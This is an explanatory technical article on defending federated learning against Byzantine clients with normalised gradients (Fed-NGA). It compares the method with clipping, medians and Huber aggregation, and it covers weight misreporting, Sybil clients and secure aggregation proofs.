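# Normalising client gradients as a defence against malicious clients in federated learning

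## Federated averaging, Byzantine clients and the normalised mean

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the devices holding them. A central server keeps the model, while the clients, which may be phones, sensors or companies, keep the data and send the server proposed changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos and typed messages that are useful for training an image classifier or keyboard are also private. Some later users, listed by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) in *FLTrust*, are Google for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, WeBank for credit risk, and more than ten pharmaceutical companies for drug discovery in the MELLODDY project.

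The server normally averages what the clients send. It cannot inspect the data behind an upload, so it cannot tell whether a client computed that upload honestly, and a single client can move the average anywhere by sending a large enough vector. Normalisation defends against this with little computation. The server divides every upload by its own length before averaging, so each client contributes a vector of length one and only its direction affects the result. *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning Employing Normalized Gradients on Non-IID Datasets* (Zuo, Fan and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this single step, called the Federated Normalized Gradients Algorithm, or Fed-NGA. Normalising discards the lengths, which carry information that honest training uses, and this loss causes most of the method's difficulties.

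### A round of gradient averaging

A model has p adjustable numbers, its parameters, which form a vector w. The loss F(w) measures how badly the model fits the training data. Its gradient ∇F(w), the vector of its p partial derivatives, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the gradient's length gives the steepness. Gradient descent trains the model by taking many small steps against the gradient. The steps shrink to zero at a stationary point, where ∇F(w) = 0. For neural networks, convergence to a stationary point is usually the most that can be proved.

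Suppose there are M clients and client m holds S_m examples. Its local loss F_m(w) is the average loss over those examples, and its weight is its share of all the data, α_m = S_m / Σ S_i. The weights add up to one and the global loss is F(w) = Σ α_m F_m(w). Gradients add in the same way, so ∇F(w) = Σ α_m ∇F_m(w), and a server that collects the local gradients can reconstruct the global one without seeing any data. A round t then runs as follows:

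1. The server sends the current parameters w(t) to the clients.
2. Each client computes a gradient g_m on its own data and uploads it.
3. The server moves the model to w(t+1) = w(t) − η Σ α_m g_m, where the learning rate η sets the step size.

McMahan and colleagues call this procedure FedSGD. In their better-known variant, federated averaging (FedAvg), each client takes several descent steps locally before the server averages the resulting models. This cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their tests. The two procedures give the same result if every client takes exactly one step on all its data. Fed-NGA modifies FedSGD, so "the plain mean" below refers to the weighted sum in step 3.

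Honest clients upload different vectors, partly because their data differ. One person's typing, for example, does not represent everyone's. McMahan and colleagues treat this mismatch, along with very unequal amounts of data, as a defining feature of the federated setting. The data heterogeneity θ bounds the mismatch in gradients: ‖∇F_m(w) − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ θ for every honest client, where the double bars denote Euclidean length. The vectors also differ because clients save computation by estimating their gradients from a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch. The sampling noise σ bounds the expected distance between that estimate and the client's full gradient.

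Larger batches reduce σ. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) note in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that the scatter is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so gradients from batches of 32, the size used in the Fed-NGA experiments, scatter about 5.7 times less than gradients from single examples. Larger batches do not reduce θ, because more computation on one client does not make its data more similar to other clients' data.

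The plain mean is unbiased despite minibatch noise and differences between clients. Minibatch estimates are correct on average, and the differences between clients cancel exactly in the weighted sum, however large they are. But these differences also make attackers harder to detect, because an unusual upload may come from an honest client.

### Byzantine clients

A Byzantine client is one that may send any vector, knows what the others send and may collude with other Byzantine clients. The word comes from distributed computing, where it describes machines that fail in arbitrary ways. Blanchard and colleagues mention stalled processes and skewed data samples as innocent causes, while Cao and colleagues consider fake clients that an attacker injects or genuine ones that an attacker takes over. The definition applies regardless of motive and also covers poisoned data, since a gradient computed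 from mislabelled examples is one of the vectors a Byzantine client could send. The server is honest, but it does not know which clients are Byzantine or how many there are.

Few real attackers would know this much. Cao and colleagues describe an attacker who typically sees only the malicious clients' data and updates, the loss function and the learning rate. Researchers assume the stronger opponent because a guarantee against it also holds against weaker ones. The guarantee still concerns only whether training reduces the loss. Cao and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which make the model perform badly overall, from targeted attacks, which leave it accurate except on inputs the attacker chooses, such as images with a hidden trigger. A proof that the model approaches a stationary point does little to rule out targeted attacks.

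The analysis depends on the total weight that Byzantine clients hold. The honest share C is the sum of α_m over honest clients, and the Byzantine share is 1 − C, which Zuo and colleagues assume to be below one half. Among fifty clients, one Byzantine client with a fifth of the data has the same share as ten with average amounts. The definition takes the weights as given. If a server relied on clients to report their own dataset sizes, a Byzantine client could claim a million examples, and dividing its vector by its length would not correct the inflated α_m. Equal or capped weights would address this problem, but the weighted mean would then reflect the global loss less accurately.

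Ten clients with equal weights are enough to show the damage. (This example is elementary arithmetic and comes from no paper.) Let nine honest clients all upload the true gradient g, and let the tenth upload −1000g. The plain mean is

(9g − 1000g) / 10 = −99.1g.

The server subtracts this from the parameters, so the model moves uphill, about a hundred times as far as it should have moved downhill. Any upload beyond −9g would have reversed the direction. A subtler attacker can upload −19g, which brings the mean to exactly −g, the length of an ordinary gradient.

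Blanchard and colleagues proved that if a server adds the uploads with fixed non-zero weights λ_i, one Byzantine client that knows the other uploads can make the total equal any target vector U. The client subtracts the weighted sum of the other uploads from U, divides by its own weight and sends the result. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, likewise observe that one Byzantine failure can completely skew the average. Changing the weights does not help unless the server can set the attacker's weight to zero, which requires knowing who the attacker is. A defence therefore has to treat the uploads non-linearly, and dividing each one by its own length is about the simplest way to do so.

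### The normalised mean

Fed-NGA keeps the round as it was and changes only the server's update:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η Σ α_m g_m / ‖g_m‖.

The normalised mean is the average of all clients' gradients, honest and Byzantine, after each gradient is divided by its norm. The server must do this division itself, because a Byzantine client would skip it.

For the same ten clients, let u = g/‖g‖ be the unit vector along the true gradient. The nine honest uploads each become u. The hostile upload of −1000g becomes −u, as would −19g or −0.001g. The normalised mean is 0.9u − 0.1u = 0.8u, so the model moves 0.8η in the right direction. The attacker shortens the step by a fifth, and could not have shortened it more by choosing a different upload length. This result depends on the nine honest clients agreeing perfectly, whereas real clients' uploads point in somewhat different directions. The alignment R,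 which is 1 in this example, measures how well honest clients agree with the true gradient. It is the weighted average, over honest clients, of the cosine between a client's upload and the true gradient.

Normalisation keeps only each gradient's direction, so θ and σ are no longer quite the right bounds. Zuo and colleagues therefore also use directional bounds, θ′ and σ′, which limit the same two distances after the gradients are scaled to unit length. The two kinds of bound can differ greatly. Near a stationary point, the global gradient is short, so a client's gradient may be close to it in absolute distance and still point the opposite way.

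Normalisation also changes the meaning of the learning rate, η. In ordinary gradient descent, the step shrinks as the gradient does. A weighted average of unit vectors has length at most one, and when the honest clients agree it stays near that length however flat the loss has become. η is therefore a distance in parameter space, and it has to fall over time for the model to settle. Zuo and colleagues started Fed-NGA at η = 1.2 on the image dataset TinyImageNet and the competing rules at 0.01.

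The update in the 2024 preprint does not handle an upload of all zeros, which a Byzantine client may send and which cannot be normalised because its length is zero. The obvious fix is to let a zero vector contribute nothing. The single-machine method in *On Robustness of the Normalized Subgradient Method with Randomly Corrupted Subgradients* (Turan, Uribe and colleagues, 2020) does the equivalent by leaving the parameters unchanged when the incoming vector is zero.

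### Running cost

For each upload, the server squares and sums the p numbers to find the vector's length, divides the weight α_m by that length, and adds the scaled vector to a running total. This takes two passes over the upload, where the plain mean takes one. The work grows in proportion to p times M, written O(pM), the same order as plain averaging. Zuo and colleagues measured 2 to 2.5 times the aggregation time of FedAvg on MNIST and CIFAR10, two standard sets of small images, roughly as expected from the operation count.

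Many robust rules take more computation because they compare uploads with one another. Blanchard and colleagues' Krum selects the upload closest to its nearest neighbours, so the server must compute the distance between every pair of uploads. This takes O(pM²) work, with 1,225 distances for fifty clients. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the uploads, has no closed formula, so the server must search for it step by step. Zuo and colleagues timed these rules with fifty clients, along with the coordinate-wise median (the middle value of each parameter separately) and centred clipping, which shortens uploads that stray far from the previous aggregate.

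| Rule | CIFAR10, 500 rounds, no attack | CIFAR10, 500 rounds, 30% Byzantine, sign-flip attack | TinyImageNet, 100 rounds, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-NGA | 0.056 s | 0.056 s | 0.23 s |
| Coordinate-wise median | 22.2 s | 30.4 s | 0.33 s |
| Krum | 21.8 s | 31.0 s | 50.9 s |
| Geometric median | 7.9 s | 19.0 s | 5.2 s |
| Centred clipping | 5.6 s | 1,006.7 s | 2.5 s |

The median takes about 400 times as long as Fed-NGA in one column and 1.5 times as long in another. Zuo and colleagues ran the smaller models with NumPy arrays and the TinyImageNet model with TensorFlow's tensor operations, so much of the 400-fold gap probably reflects the software. The absolute times are also small, since Krum's 21.8 seconds is only 0.04 seconds a round. The CIFAR10 network has roughly 800,000 parameters, by a count from its layer sizes. At four bytes per parameter, one gradient would take about three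 seconds to upload over the 1 MB/s connection that McMahan and colleagues treat as typical for a phone. The choice of rule therefore hardly affects the length of a round at this scale. It would matter with thousands of clients or far larger models, where Krum's pairwise distances would take much longer to compute.

The sign-flip column shows that centred clipping slows down by a factor of 180 when the Byzantine clients upload −3 times the sum of the honest gradients. An attacker can therefore waste the server's time even without spoiling the model. Fed-NGA avoids this slowdown because it performs the same operations whatever the vectors contain.

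The normalised mean needs little information in advance, which may be a better reason to use it than its speed. Krum needs an upper limit on the number of Byzantine clients, as does the trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter. FLTrust, the defence of Cao and colleagues, needs a small clean dataset on the server. Fed-NGA needs neither, and its only setting to tune is the learning rate.

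### Where the method came from

Normalised gradients began as an optimisation technique rather than a defence. *Beyond Convexity* (Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) traces normalised gradient descent to a 1984 paper by Yurii Nesterov on quasi-convex functions, which, roughly speaking, have a single valley. Ordinary gradient descent moves slowly across plateaus, where gradients are tiny, and overshoots at cliffs, where they are huge. Normalised descent avoids both problems by ignoring the gradient's length. Hazan and colleagues extended the guarantee to minibatch gradients, but only above a minimum batch size, and showed that the method can diverge if the batch is too small. Normalising noisy gradients is therefore riskier than averaging them, even when every client is honest.

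In 2020, Turan and colleagues studied normalised descent as a defence against corrupted gradients. In their setting, an adversary replaces each gradient in a single stream, with probability p, by an arbitrary vector. Ordinary descent can fail even for small p, because the adversary can make its vectors as long as necessary. For convex functions whose gradient always lies within an angle φ of the direction leading away from the nearest minimum, they proved that normalised descent still converges if p is below cos φ / (1 + cos φ). This limit is one half when φ is zero and about 0.41 when φ is 45 degrees. Their sequel, *Robust Distributed Optimization With Randomly Corrupted Gradients* (2021), extends the method to many machines and applies robust averaging twice before normalising, once over each machine's recent gradients and once across machines.

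FLTrust is even closer to Fed-NGA. Its server computes an update on the clean dataset, rescales every client's update to the same length, and averages them using trust scores as weights, which fall to zero for updates that point away from the server's. If the weights were equal, the result would be a normalised mean multiplied by the length of the server's update. Rescaling client updates to limit attacks was therefore not new when Fed-NGA appeared in 2024. Fed-NGA's contribution was to use rescaling as the only defence and to attempt a convergence proof for clients with differing data.

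That proof changed between versions. In the 2024 preprint, honest clients compute gradients on all their data and, according to the theorem, the gradient length tends to zero given only a directional bound. In the NeurIPS 2025 version, *Efficient Federated Learning against Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity*, Zuo, Yan and colleagues claim convergence only to a neighbourhood of stationary points under general assumptions. Their bound still allows a nonzero gradient length after infinitely many rounds. This residual error disappears only under further conditions, which they describe as mild.

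## How unit length limits what one client can do

The limit on the attacker in the ten-client example holds for any uploads, even if the honest clients disagree, because the length of a sum of vectors never exceeds the sum of their lengths (the triangle inequality).

### Bounds on the aggregate

Let u_m = g_m / ‖g_m‖ be client m's upload after normalisation, and let G = Σ α_m u_m be the normalised mean. (The bounds that follow are elementary and come from no paper.) Each u_m has length one and the weights add up to one, so

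‖G‖ ≤ Σ α_m ‖u_m‖ = 1.

One round therefore moves the model by at most η, whatever the clients send.

If client m replaces its upload while the others keep theirs, the aggregate G moves by α_m(u_m′ − u_m). Two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, when they point in opposite directions, so the client can move the aggregate by at most 2α_m. With fifty equally weighted clients, this limit is 0.04. Privacy research relies on a similar bound. Shulgin, Khirirat and Richtárik (2025) explain in *Smoothed Normalization for Efficient Distributed Private Optimization* that private training hides each contribution under random noise, and the noise has to grow with the greatest length a contribution can have.

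The sum G equals H + B, where H is the sum of the honest clients' terms and B is the sum of the Byzantine clients' terms. The Byzantine weights add up to 1 − C, so B has length at most 1 − C. The attackers therefore cannot move G outside a ball of radius 1 − C around H, but two attackers of equal weight are enough to reach every point in it.

No such ball exists for the plain mean, where client m moves the aggregate by α_m‖g_m′ − g_m‖, which has no upper limit.

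### Limited influence is not rejection

These bounds cap what attackers contribute, but the contribution still counts. Suppose every honest client sends exactly the same direction u. Then H = Cu, and the attackers can add any vector of length up to 1 − C. The aggregate tilts furthest from u when it just touches the edge of the ball, at an angle of

arcsin((1 − C) / C).

To reach it, the attackers send a vector at right angles to the resulting aggregate, which means mostly sideways and slightly backwards. (The formula and the table are elementary geometry.)

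| Byzantine share | Largest tilt | Angle between u and the attackers' vector | Length of the tilted aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4° | 96.4° | 0.89 |
| 20% | 14.5° | 104.5° | 0.77 |
| 30% | 25.4° | 115.4° | 0.63 |
| 40% | 41.8° | 131.8° | 0.45 |

As the share approaches one half, the tilt approaches 90 degrees. Beyond one half, the attackers can point the aggregate anywhere.

If more than half the clients send the same vector, the coordinate-wise median equals that vector, whatever the rest send. Any robust aggregation rule likewise returns the honest vector when all honest clients agree, because the distance between its output and the honest average is at most a constant times the spread of the honest uploads, which is then zero. The normalised mean does not guarantee this at any Byzantine share above zero.

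A rule that returns the majority's vector is risky when one client is the majority. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight aggregation rules on medical data, keeping the records divided among hospitals or regions as they were in reality. In a skin-lesion dataset from six centres, one centre holds 53.4% of the training images. With weights based on dataset size, the coordinate-wise and geometric medians returned that centre's update even when nobody attacked, and the other five centres had almost no influence. A normalised mean would give that centre 53.4% of the weight and the others the rest, but it would also have no guarantee if that centre turned Byzantine.

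In robust statistics, the influence function of an estimator is the rate at which the estimate moves when a tiny weight ε shifts to a new data point x. For the normalised mean G, this shift gives (1 − ε)G + εx/‖x‖, so the influence function is x/‖x‖ − G, which is never longer than 2. For the plain mean, it is x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x moves away. Some estimators, called redescending, reject distant points by giving them no influence at all. Tukey's biweight is a well-known example. The normalised mean limits the influence of distant points but does not reject them, so an upload a million times longer than all the others still contributes a full unit vector.

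A server could discard uploads of unusual length before normalising. This would catch broken devices, but a competent attacker would send a vector of ordinary length, which would have the same influence after normalising.

### What an attacker keeps

An attacker can still choose the direction of its gradient and concentrate it on a few parameters. Suppose the honest clients agree on a direction that is spread evenly over the roughly 800,000 parameters of the CIFAR10 network. Each entry of their unit vector is then about 0.0011. One Byzantine client among fifty can put its whole length on a single parameter and contribute 0.02 to the average there, about 18 times as much as the other 49 clients combined. By the same arithmetic, it could instead reverse the movement of about 330 parameters at once. Real gradients are less even, so these figures are only illustrative, but limiting the length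 of the whole vector gives little protection to a small set of parameters. This is one reason why the bounds provide little information about targeted attacks.

Attackers can displace the model by up to η(1 − C) in each round. If they push in the same direction every time and the learning rate is constant, they can displace it by up to η(1 − C)T over T rounds. Pushes of the same length in random directions would largely cancel and typically move the model only about η(1 − C)√T, which is about 22 times less after 500 rounds.

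The totals can be large. On CIFAR10, Zuo and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 1 to about 0.71 over 500 rounds, and the steps sum to roughly 414. Attackers with a 30% share could therefore push the model a total distance of 124 in one direction. For comparison, PyTorch's default random initialisation would give this network a parameter vector about 15 long. (Both lengths are calculations from the published settings.)

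This total counts only the attackers' pushes. The model will usually end up closer than this to the path it would have taken without them, because the honest gradients change as it moves and pull it back where the loss rises steeply. Drift persists where the loss is flat or the honest clients disagree, because H is short there. Zuo and colleagues' same-value attack, which sends a vector of ones every round, cut Fed-NGA's CIFAR10 accuracy from 54% to 29% at this share.

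A falling learning rate slows the drift but does not bound it. The convergence theorems for Fed-NGA require the step sizes to sum to infinity so that the model can move as far as necessary, which means the attackers' total push is also unbounded.

Worker momentum is the usual remedy for attacks that spread their harm over many rounds. Each client uploads a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. EPFL Center for Digital Trust's *Byzantine Robust Optimizer* combines momentum with clipping, and *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) adapts the combination to training without a server. Averaging over rounds cancels much of the minibatch noise, so honest uploads agree more closely and a steady push is easier for a rule that compares uploads with a reference to detect. The normalised mean makes no such comparison. Momentum would lengthen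 its honest part H but leave the attackers' limit of η(1 − C) per round unchanged.

### Weights that clients report themselves

Every bound so far takes the weights α_m as given. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan et al., 2021) points out that the server has no effective way to check declared dataset sizes without seeing private data.

In one experiment in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020) divided the 60,000 MNIST training images among 100 clients and let a single attacker claim to have 10 million examples. Accuracy fell quickly, even when the server used a median or a trimmed mean. The claim gave the attacker about 99.4% of the total weight, so a weighted mean of normalised gradients would have pointed almost exactly in the attacker's direction.

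Their remedy is to cap the declared sizes. The server decides what fraction of clients might be Byzantine and how much weight that fraction may hold. It then reduces any declared size above a cap to that cap, using the highest cap that keeps the largest clients, up to that fraction, within the weight limit. In an invented example, nine clients declare 1,000 examples each and the tenth declares a million. If one client in ten may be Byzantine and may hold at most 20% of the weight, the cap is 2,250, since 2,250 / (9,000 + 2,250) = 0.2. The liar's weight falls from 99.1% to 20%. Portnoy and colleagues allowed the suspect tenth of clients up to half the weight. That limit is too high for the normalised mean, because its tilt reaches 90 degrees at one half. When all clients were honest, capping barely reduced accuracy compared with using the true weights. Ignoring the sizes altogether reduced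 it more, especially with the median.

A cap cannot detect a client that declares an ordinary dataset size but holds much less data. Shi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10 with twenty clients, all given equal weight. The honest clients had 2,500 images each, while the attackers had only 100 each and did nothing malicious beyond training on too little data. With 40% attackers, accuracy fell by 20% under two distance-based defences, compared with 2% to 5% for label flipping and sign flipping. Part of the loss must come from the missing data, because the twenty clients together held 30,800 images, whereas an all-honest group would have had 50,000. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of giving the attackers' updates equal weight.

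Malkani's experiments separate the effect of malicious updates from the effect of losing the attacker's honest data by repeating each attacked run without the attacker. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked, the unweighted medians, trimmed mean and centred clipping lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points because its honest data were missing, and only 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the malicious updates. Changing how uploads are combined cannot recover data that a client withholds.

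Equal weights remove the incentive to lie about size. They would also reduce the largest centre's share from 53.4% to one sixth, for which the tilt limit is 11.5 degrees. But they lower accuracy when every client is honest. On the skin-lesion data, plain averaging scored 54.8% with size weights and 49.6% with equal weights. Malkani recommends a compromise in which the server filters the uploads without weights, then applies size weights to those that remain. A normalised mean has no filtering step, so a server that uses it has to choose between equal, capped and full size weights. For small groups with one dominant member, equal or tightly capped weights look safer, although Malkani did not test the normalised mean.

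### Fake identities

Equal weights create an incentive for a different fraud, the Sybil attack, in which an attacker registers fake clients to gain influence. Three fake clients alongside ten honest ones hold 23% of the weight, and ten hold half. To account for both kinds of fraud, *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) defines the Byzantine share as the larger of the attackers' share of clients and their share of samples. However, it assumes that this share is small, and an aggregation rule cannot stop an attacker from registering more fake clients.

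Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, simulated ten hospitals training a model to predict patient deaths. The robust rules they tested worked while fake participants were a minority, but all of them failed once fakes made up half the participants and trained on real records with reversed labels. Clipping long updates stopped only fakes that sent random vectors. Updates computed from mislabelled records have ordinary lengths, so dividing them by their length would not weaken them either.

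One response is to look for fake clients that behave alike. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, a defence that lowers the weight of clients whose contributions resemble each other too closely. Tertulino and colleagues found that it stopped near-identical fakes but failed when the attacker varied their updates. A short calculation shows that, under normalisation, such variation can preserve most of the attack's strength. Suppose each fake adds its own noise vector to the common attack vector. The noise is as long as the attack vector, at right angles to it and to the other fakes' noise, and the same in every round. The cosine between any two fakes then drops from 1 to 0.5, but each still contributes 71% of its weight in the intended direction.

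Controlling who may join is more reliable. Tertulino and colleagues had a licensing authority issue digital credentials to hospitals and accepted updates only from credential holders. This kept performance at its attack-free level even when fake clients made up 60% of would-be participants, and the checks added about 1% to training time on a local test network. The checks did not stop genuine hospitals that reversed their own labels. Taking the coordinate-wise median of the accepted updates handled both attacks.

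No licensing board registers phone users, and the operator may not want to know who they are. Google's system design, *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), therefore uses Android's remote attestation, which confirms that an upload comes from a genuine device and application without identifying the user. *Project Florida* (2023) likewise requires devices to pass an integrity check before they join. With attestation, an attacker needs a real device for each fake identity, which should deter casual attackers. However, attestation does not limit how many devices one attacker owns or verify that the data on a device are genuine.

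### Zero and near-zero uploads

The bounds above still hold if the server lets an upload of zero contribute nothing, and a Byzantine client that sends one gives up its influence. The server should also reject uploads containing values such as "not a number", which would remain after the division and spread to the whole model.

When the model already fits a client's data well, the client may compute a very short gradient that is almost entirely minibatch noise, and normalisation then gives this noise the same length as every other client's gradient. Smoothed normalisation, which Shulgin and colleagues adopted from earlier work on private training, replaces g/‖g‖ with g/(a + ‖g‖), where a is a small positive constant. The result is zero when g is zero and never longer than one, so the bounds on a client's influence still hold. With a = 0.01, gradients of length 1, 0.01 and 0.001 are rescaled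 to lengths of about 0.99, 0.5 and 0.09.

The constant a, however, weakens the protection late in training. Honest gradients shrink as the model approaches a stationary point, whereas attackers can always send vectors long enough to count in full. If 20% of clients are Byzantine and the honest clients agree on a gradient of length 0.01, setting a = 0.01 instead of 0 cuts the honest clients' combined contribution from 0.8 to 0.4, while the attackers still contribute 0.2. The largest angle by which the attackers can tilt the aggregate then rises from 14.5 to 30 degrees. (This simple calculation is not taken from a paper.) A server that uses smoothed normalisation for robustness should therefore keep a well below the gradient lengths it expects at the end of training.

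### Unit length when the server sees only sums

Uploads can reveal private training data. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that show the server only the sum of the uploads. The server then cannot divide each upload by its length, so clients have to normalise their own vectors and prove that they have done so.

A proof that the length is at most one is enough to preserve the bounds, because an attacker that sends a shorter vector only reduces its own influence. *Armadillo* (2025) builds such a proof from the fact that every non-negative integer is a sum of four squares. The client rounds its vector's entries to integers, which makes the squared length an integer too. A client within the limit can therefore find four integers whose squares add up to the squared limit minus its squared length. If the vector is too long, this difference is negative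 and no such integers exist. A zero-knowledge proof then shows the server that the client knows four such integers, without revealing them or the vector.

Such proofs can greatly increase the amount of data a client sends. In *RoFL* (2021), a client with 262,000 parameters had to send 75 MB to prove a limit on Euclidean length, 72 times the size of the bare update. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) reduces the work with a probabilistic check, in which the chance of passing depends on how far an upload exceeds the limit. A vector slightly over the limit may therefore pass, which loosens the bound on that client's influence by the same factor.

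Proving a limit on each entry also takes fewer resources than proving one on the whole length. *RoFL* needed 51 MB to prove the entry-wise limit, and *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* replaced the Euclidean limit in centred clipping with an entry-wise one to make its proofs efficient. An entry-wise limit works poorly for a normalised mean, because a vector of 800,000 parameters whose entries are all at most one in size can have a length of 894. Tightening the limit on each entry to 1/894 would keep the length to at most one, but it would also exclude honest gradients that have a few large entries.

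In other designs, several parties check the length jointly. *PRECAD* (2021) splits each update into random shares for separate servers, which test the length and learn only whether the update is valid. The update stays private only if the servers do not pool their shares. In *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2025), the clients hold the shares instead. Each client scales its update to unit length, rounds it and sends shares of it to all the others. The clients then compute shares of its squared length, and the server combines these to recover that number alone. If the number differs from one by more than a small tolerance for rounding, the server excludes the client that sent the update.

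The protocol hides the updates even from an opponent with unlimited computing power, as long as not too many participants collude. In the basic version, ByITFL, each of n clients sends on the order of n⁴ numbers per round in addition to its share of the vector data. For fifty clients, n⁴ is more than six million. In a second version, LoByITFL, this number grows only in proportion to n, but a trusted third party must hand out random numbers before training starts.

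## Clipping, sign voting and medians compared with the normalised mean

Several other rules also limit what one client can do in a single round. They differ in how much of an upload's length they keep and in how they treat uploads that disagree with the rest. Five clients with equal weights and a model with two parameters are enough to compare them. (The uploads are invented, and the outputs below are elementary calculations that come from no paper.)

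| Client | Upload | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 5 |
| 2 | (5, 12) | 13 |
| 3 | (12, 5) | 13 |
| 4 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 |
| 5, honest | (1.6, 1.2) | 2 |
| 5, Byzantine | (−40, −30) | 50 |

The honest average is (4.68, 4.12) when all five clients are honest and (5.45, 4.85) when client 5 is Byzantine. Both point about 42° above the horizontal axis. The attack nearly reverses the direction of the plain mean, which becomes (−3.64, −2.12). The normalised mean is (0.74, 0.38) without the attack and (0.42, 0.14) with it. These point 14° and 23° away from the honest average, respectively. Most of this error comes from client 4, whose short upload points away from the others and which normalisation gives the same weight as uploads thirteen times as long.

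### Clipping at a fixed length

Norm clipping shortens long uploads and leaves the others alone. With a threshold c, the server replaces each upload g by

min(1, c/‖g‖) g

and averages the results. If c is below the length of every upload, all of them end up with length c and the average is c times the normalised mean. In the example this happens for any c up to 1. With c = 5, the server shortens only the uploads of clients 2 and 3 and the attack vector. Client 4 then keeps its small weight, and the output stays within about 3° of the honest average in both runs.

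Honest gradients shrink during training, so a fixed clipping threshold c that clips every upload at the start may clip no honest upload at the end. The honest part of the aggregate is then an unbiased average, which the normalised mean never provides. But, as with smoothed normalisation, attackers can still upload vectors of the maximum length, here c. If 20% of clients are Byzantine and the honest clients agree on a gradient of length ℓ, the attackers can reduce the aggregate along that gradient to 0.8ℓ − 0.2c, which is negative once ℓ falls below c/4. Under normalisation it would stay positive, because every upload has the same length.

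### The formal definition of a robust rule

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, use a definition that covers most of the well-known rules. Suppose at most f of M clients are Byzantine. A rule A is (f, κ)-robust if, for any uploads and for every group S of M − f clients,

‖A(g_1, …, g_M) − ḡ_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{m∈S} ‖g_m − ḡ_S‖²,

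where ḡ_S is the average upload in S. The sum on the right, divided by the size of the group, is the group's spread. The inequality has to hold for every group because the server does not know which one is honest. The constant κ cannot be smaller than f/(M − 2f), which is one third when 20% of clients are Byzantine.

The normalised mean does not meet this definition for any κ. If all clients upload the same vector of length 2, the spread is zero, so a robust rule must return that vector, but the normalised mean returns half of it. It also fails for identical uploads of any length other than one. Multiplying the result by a typical upload length would not make the rule meet the definition, because even one attacker could still change the aggregate's direction.

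The error in direction matters more than the error in length, since the learning rate can correct the length. Because Fed-NGA fails the definition, convergence theorems for robust rules do not cover it, and it needs its own proof.

Allouah and colleagues prove that fixed clipping has the same defect, even when the server applies a robust rule to the clipped uploads. In their proof, the honest uploads are identical and have length 2c, where c is the clipping threshold, so a robust method would have to return that common vector. Clipping halves each upload before the rule is applied, so the rule has to return the halved vector, and the combined method is not robust.

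They show that if at least one honest upload is left unclipped, clipping increases κ by at most the number of clipped honest uploads divided by the number of unclipped ones. This bound does not cover the normalised mean, which corresponds to a threshold below the norm of every upload. In their MNIST experiments, with ten honest clients holding very different data and three attackers, a fixed threshold of 2 protected a trimmed mean against sign flipping, but training failed completely under label flipping. They therefore propose a threshold that adapts to the uploads.

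### The geometric median and the Huber loss

The geometric median is the point v that minimises Σ ‖v − g_m‖. Each upload pulls v towards itself with a force of one, however far away it is, and the median lies where the pulls balance. At the origin the average pull is exactly the normalised mean, so the normalised mean is the direction of the first descent step in a search for the median from zero. A single step does not measure how far apart the uploads are, so the normalised mean cannot return a vector on which the honest clients agree.

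In the example, the geometric median is client 1's upload, (4, 3), in both runs. Client 5's honest upload and its attack vector lie in the same direction from (4, 3), so replacing one with the other doesn't move the median.

The median's weakness is that it differs from the average even when every client is honest. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* combines the two by minimising Σ φ(‖v − g_m‖), weighted by dataset size, where

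φ(r) = r²/2 for r ≤ T, and φ(r) = Tr − T²/2 for r > T.

Uploads within distance T of the estimate pull on it in proportion to their distance, as in an average, and those further away pull with a constant force T. A very large T gives the plain mean, while T close to zero gives the geometric median. The server finds the minimum by repeatedly taking a weighted average of the uploads, giving an upload at distance r from the current estimate the weight min(1, T/r).

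With T = 10, the server recovers exactly the plain mean when all five clients are honest. Under attack, the four honest uploads stay within the threshold, and the solution is their average moved by T/4 = 2.5 towards the attack vector, which gives (3.47, 3.33). Sending a vector a thousand times longer would not move the solution further, but the attacker still shifts it however distant the attack vector is.

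Centred clipping works in almost the same way. It starts from an estimate, clips each upload's deviation from it and adds the average clipped deviation to the estimate. According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), these steps are gradient descent on the Huber loss. If the estimate starts at zero, the first step is ordinary norm clipping. The paper also notes that centred clipping returns its starting point as the threshold goes to zero. The minimum of the Huber loss still tends to the geometric median, but a fixed number of steps doesn't reach it because no step is longer than the threshold.

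Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, prove that centred clipping and Huber aggregation are equivalent and that both are robust as long as fewer than half the clients are Byzantine. Their proof needs a particular threshold:

T² = ((M − f)/f) · (squared distance from the current estimate to the honest average + honest spread).

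The server does not have either quantity in the brackets, so Wang and colleagues estimate the average with a coordinate-wise median and the spread with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median.

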